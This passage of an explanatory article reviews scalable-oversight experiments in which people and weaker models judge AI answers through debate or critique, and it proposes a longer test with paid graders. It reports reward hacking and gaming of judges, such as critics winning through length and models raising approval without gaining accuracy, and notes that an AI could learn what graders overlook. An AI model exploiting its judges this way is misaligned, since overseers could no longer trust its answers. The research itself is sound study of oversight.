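Reading both arguments had no clear effect on overall accuracy, but it did help when the AI was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance. Across both groups, people correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions the AI had originally got wrong. In 20 of those 72 cases, the AI gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them, which took real skill but wouldn't catch an AI whose mistakes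 were consistent.

The second experiment gave judges more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of research questions from GPT-4, meant to help them check its answer. Everyone earned $17.50 per question, and those in a second wave could earn another $15 for each correct answer on 45 of the questions.

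| What people had | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer, research questions and web search | 73% |
| GPT-4's answer and web search | 74% |
| Web search only (ten people) | 73% |
| GPT-4 alone, for comparison | 75% |

The list of questions didn't help, possibly because experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to be useful. Two of the ten people without AI scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing the answers may have pulled people toward GPT-4's level of accuracy, which would help weak researchers and hold back strong ones, but ten people are too few to be sure.

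People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching a question, even when the answer was wrong. This was also true of those who could earn the bonus. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. People may have taken support for any part of the AI's explanation as support for its conclusion.

In one question, judges had to choose which of two Lojban sentences correctly translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differed by one word, which meant "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. A judge who confirmed the translation of "at the funeral" would have checked part of the AI's explanation but learned nothing about which answer was right.

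Confirmation bias may be only part of the explanation. Misleading or confusing websites could also have strengthened a wrong belief, as happened in some of the earlier experiments on searching for news. Still, 20 minutes of paid research evidently didn't make people reliable at finding the AI's mistakes.

Recchia and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare oversight methods with simply accepting the AI's answer. They warn that judges who haven't seen an answer may be biased if they can guess what the AI would say. Their reanalysis of a 2022 experiment, in which people using a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone, suggests that some of the benefit came from people having knowledge the chatbot lacked. That advantage will shrink as models gain knowledge.

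When they published in July 2025, they knew of no public test in which an oversight method had helped human judges more than a modern AI did when it was free to defend its own answer. Two large 2026 experiments with human judges didn't make that comparison.

### Newer tests with people

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports experiments with 507 people recruited online. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about scientific and technical developments that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers had about half the judges start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. For example, someone who believed no supersonic aircraft had ever existed might misjudge a question about an accident involving one.

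Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. The improvement is encouraging because people had to give up mistaken beliefs. But 58% isn't much better than guessing between two answers, and judging from the published percentages, that group had only about 92 people, too few to rule out guessing. The result is more convincing when the group is combined with people who read debates before discussing them with others in groups. Together, they were right 61% of the time.

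Combining judges' verdicts helped more. When the researchers pooled them into group votes, giving confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Discussion did not improve accuracy, as people were right 63% of the time after reading the debate and 62% after talking it over. A developer could therefore have several judges read the same debate and vote without paying them to discuss it.

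The other experiment tested whether a debater could gain an advantage through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read a debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, needless jargon, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to frame what followed. This side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Participants earned $4.50 for about 15 minutes' work, plus 50 cents if they chose the culprit.

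The tactics moved verdicts toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Only 30% of participants could later say which side had used them. Those who could were less likely to have chosen that side, which might mean that noticing the tactics helped people resist them. But the researchers asked after the verdict, so some participants may have just named the side they had rejected.

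Liu and colleagues also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. They attribute the difference to speaking order. But the study used only four stories and fixed the order within each one, so the two stories in which that side spoke first may just have been easier.

The 8.6-point shift shows that debate doesn't cancel out rhetoric, even when an opponent can reply. Nobody judged the stories without a debate, so we can't tell whether debate is worse than the alternatives. The researchers instructed the AI to use these tactics and didn't test whether training would teach a debater to use them. They also kept only debates in which the tactics had swayed at least one of six AI judges.

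### Replacing the judge with a model

Because training an AI can require huge numbers of verdicts, much recent research uses a weaker AI model as the judge. Three papers from 2026 show the promise and problems of this approach.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a programming problem or visual puzzle, a second model critique the solution, and a weaker model judge whether the solution was correct. They compared this with having only the first model defend its work. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it labels right and wrong answers. Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale for three of five combinations of models and made no difference for the other two.

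The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked its criticisms. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and after hearing from the critic, the judge became much less likely to verify anything and instead summarized the disagreement. A single critique worked as well as a longer exchange. If this carries over to people, a judge may need one good critic and the ability to check its criticisms.

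In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind went further and used a judge's verdicts to train a Gemini model on mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker version of the model. RLAIF is like RLHF, except that an AI gives the feedback. Reward hacking means earning high marks by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The benefit depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably exploit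 the judge unless developers restrict them.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows how badly training can go without an opponent. A small model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers, and trained on the results. It had to answer without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy at about 20%. Training raised the share of answers the judge approved from 72% to 94%, but accuracy didn't improve. When three judges from different model families had to agree, they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. When the model could reason step by step, the gap between approval and accuracy was only about 9 to 13 percentage points.

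When the judge had to commit to its own answer first, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 72% to 1.2%. This worked because the judge could solve about 93% of these problems when allowed to reason. The people in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues also answered first, but their answers were little better than guesses. The same is likely to be true of people's answers to the hard questions that scalable oversight is meant for.

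### What a model judge can show about people

Model judges are useful for studying how an AI learns to exploit a judge that never changes. Researchers can collect tens of thousands of verdicts and repeat the training with a different critic or word limit, which would be slow and expensive with human judges. If a method fails even with a judge that reads every word, developers have good reason to fix it before trying it with people.

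But a model's accuracy is a poor estimate of a person's. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, people judging debates were right 88% of the time and the best model judge 76%. People tended to be underconfident in their verdicts, while models were overconfident. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate improved one model's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while another's fell from 85% to 79%, possibly by chance. Both models answered most questions correctly before debate, so they were poor substitutes for people who didn't know the answers.

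Model judges also don't get tired, worry about deadlines, or skip checks to save effort. They can fail to verify a claim, as they did in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, but more pay or rest won't help. Zhang and colleagues, whose theory of checking includes effort and fatigue, say that their simulations with models can't estimate how reliable people are. A method that works with a model judge has passed a test of its logic and incentives, but it still has to work with people who are tired or rushed.

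### How tests differ from real use

Experiments with people can miss the same problems if the work is short and errors are common.

| Experiment | Judges | How often the advice was wrong | Work per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 19 debaters and researchers | Half of consultancies; one side of every debate | Occasional sessions over several months |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 screened annotators | Half of consultancies; one side of every debate | 47 questions over four weeks |
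| Recchia and colleagues, second experiment | 106 freelancers | A quarter of answers | 48 questions over several weeks |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | 507 people recruited online | Half of consultancies; one side of every debate | One topic |
| Liu and colleagues | 369 people recruited online | One side of every debate | One debate, about 15 minutes in total |

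Professional review has had similarly short tests. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment in which people reviewed 12 court cases with or without AI recommendations. They had at most ten minutes per case, so the reviews took no more than two hours. If time ran out, the website marked any unanswered requirement as satisfied. Participants received a $100 gift card and free dinner, which might keep someone attentive for an evening, but the experiment provides little evidence of how attentive reviewers would be after dozens of cases in routine work.

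Testing a judge on answers that are often wrong makes the judge look more useful than they may be in practice, where errors may be rarer. Suppose a judge accepts 88% of right answers and 12% of wrong ones. If half of the answers are wrong, the judge is right 88% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who accepts everything. If only 20 answers in 1,000 are wrong, the judge is still right 88% of the time, but someone who accepts everything is right 98% of the time. The judge catches about 18 of the 20 errors but also rejects about 118 right answers, which may be worthwhile if the errors are dangerous.

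The example assumes the judge stays equally alert when errors are rare, but the research on rare targets and the vigilance decrement suggests many people wouldn't. One side of a traditional debate is always wrong, which keeps judges alert. In the newer format, a critic may agree with the answer, so a judge overseeing a good AI could go days without seeing a serious mistake.

Experiments can also make judges look worse than they would be in practice. Most of these judges were laypeople, and the researchers deliberately chose unfamiliar topics or withheld the evidence, which a developer hiring specialists would not do. Hired judges could therefore do better or worse than the 88% figure.

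Researchers can also score judges only on questions with known answers, which excludes much of the work that developers most need people to judge. A judge who finds a misquoted sentence in a story may miss a bad assumption in a research plan.

### A test closer to the job

A better study would hire professional graders to do ordinary work for six weeks. Suppose 120 people each judge 40 AI answers a day. Half see only the answer, and half also see a critic's assessment, which may agree with the answer. Within each half, the researchers randomly assign people to a stream in which either 2% or 20% of the answers are wrong. They tell everyone that the AI makes mistakes, but not how often, and give no feedback on verdicts. Pay doesn't depend on accuracy.

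The wrong answers should be mistakes an AI really made, since planted ones may be easier to recognize. Good sources would be software with extensive hidden tests and legal or medical questions that specialists have settled. Before the study, experts with plenty of time should confirm that a grader with the same materials could find each error. Otherwise, graders might miss an error only because it was impossible to find.

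In the 2% groups, each judge would see about 24 wrong answers over the six weeks. With 30 judges, each group would see about 120 errors in the first week and 120 in the last. That is enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%, but not one from 80% to 75%. The researchers should also vary when errors appear during the day, record which materials people open, and measure how well people tell right answers from wrong ones by counting how many of each they reject.

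The study would take about 28,800 hours of grading, which would cost about $1.4 million at $50 an hour. That is far more than an experiment with people recruited online for 15 minutes would cost, but a developer that intends to rely on human judges could afford it.

Comparing the 2% and 20% groups would show whether tests with frequent errors overstate how many mistakes people catch. Comparing the first and last weeks would show whether short tests overstate it too. If critics keep the catch rate high in both comparisons, the case for relying on hired judges becomes much stronger. If not, the developer could try shorter shifts or more judges per answer.

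The researchers could then train an AI on the graders' verdicts and have the same graders check its new answers. If the AI had learned what they overlook, they might accept more wrong answers in the seventh week than in the previous six, even while checking just as carefully.
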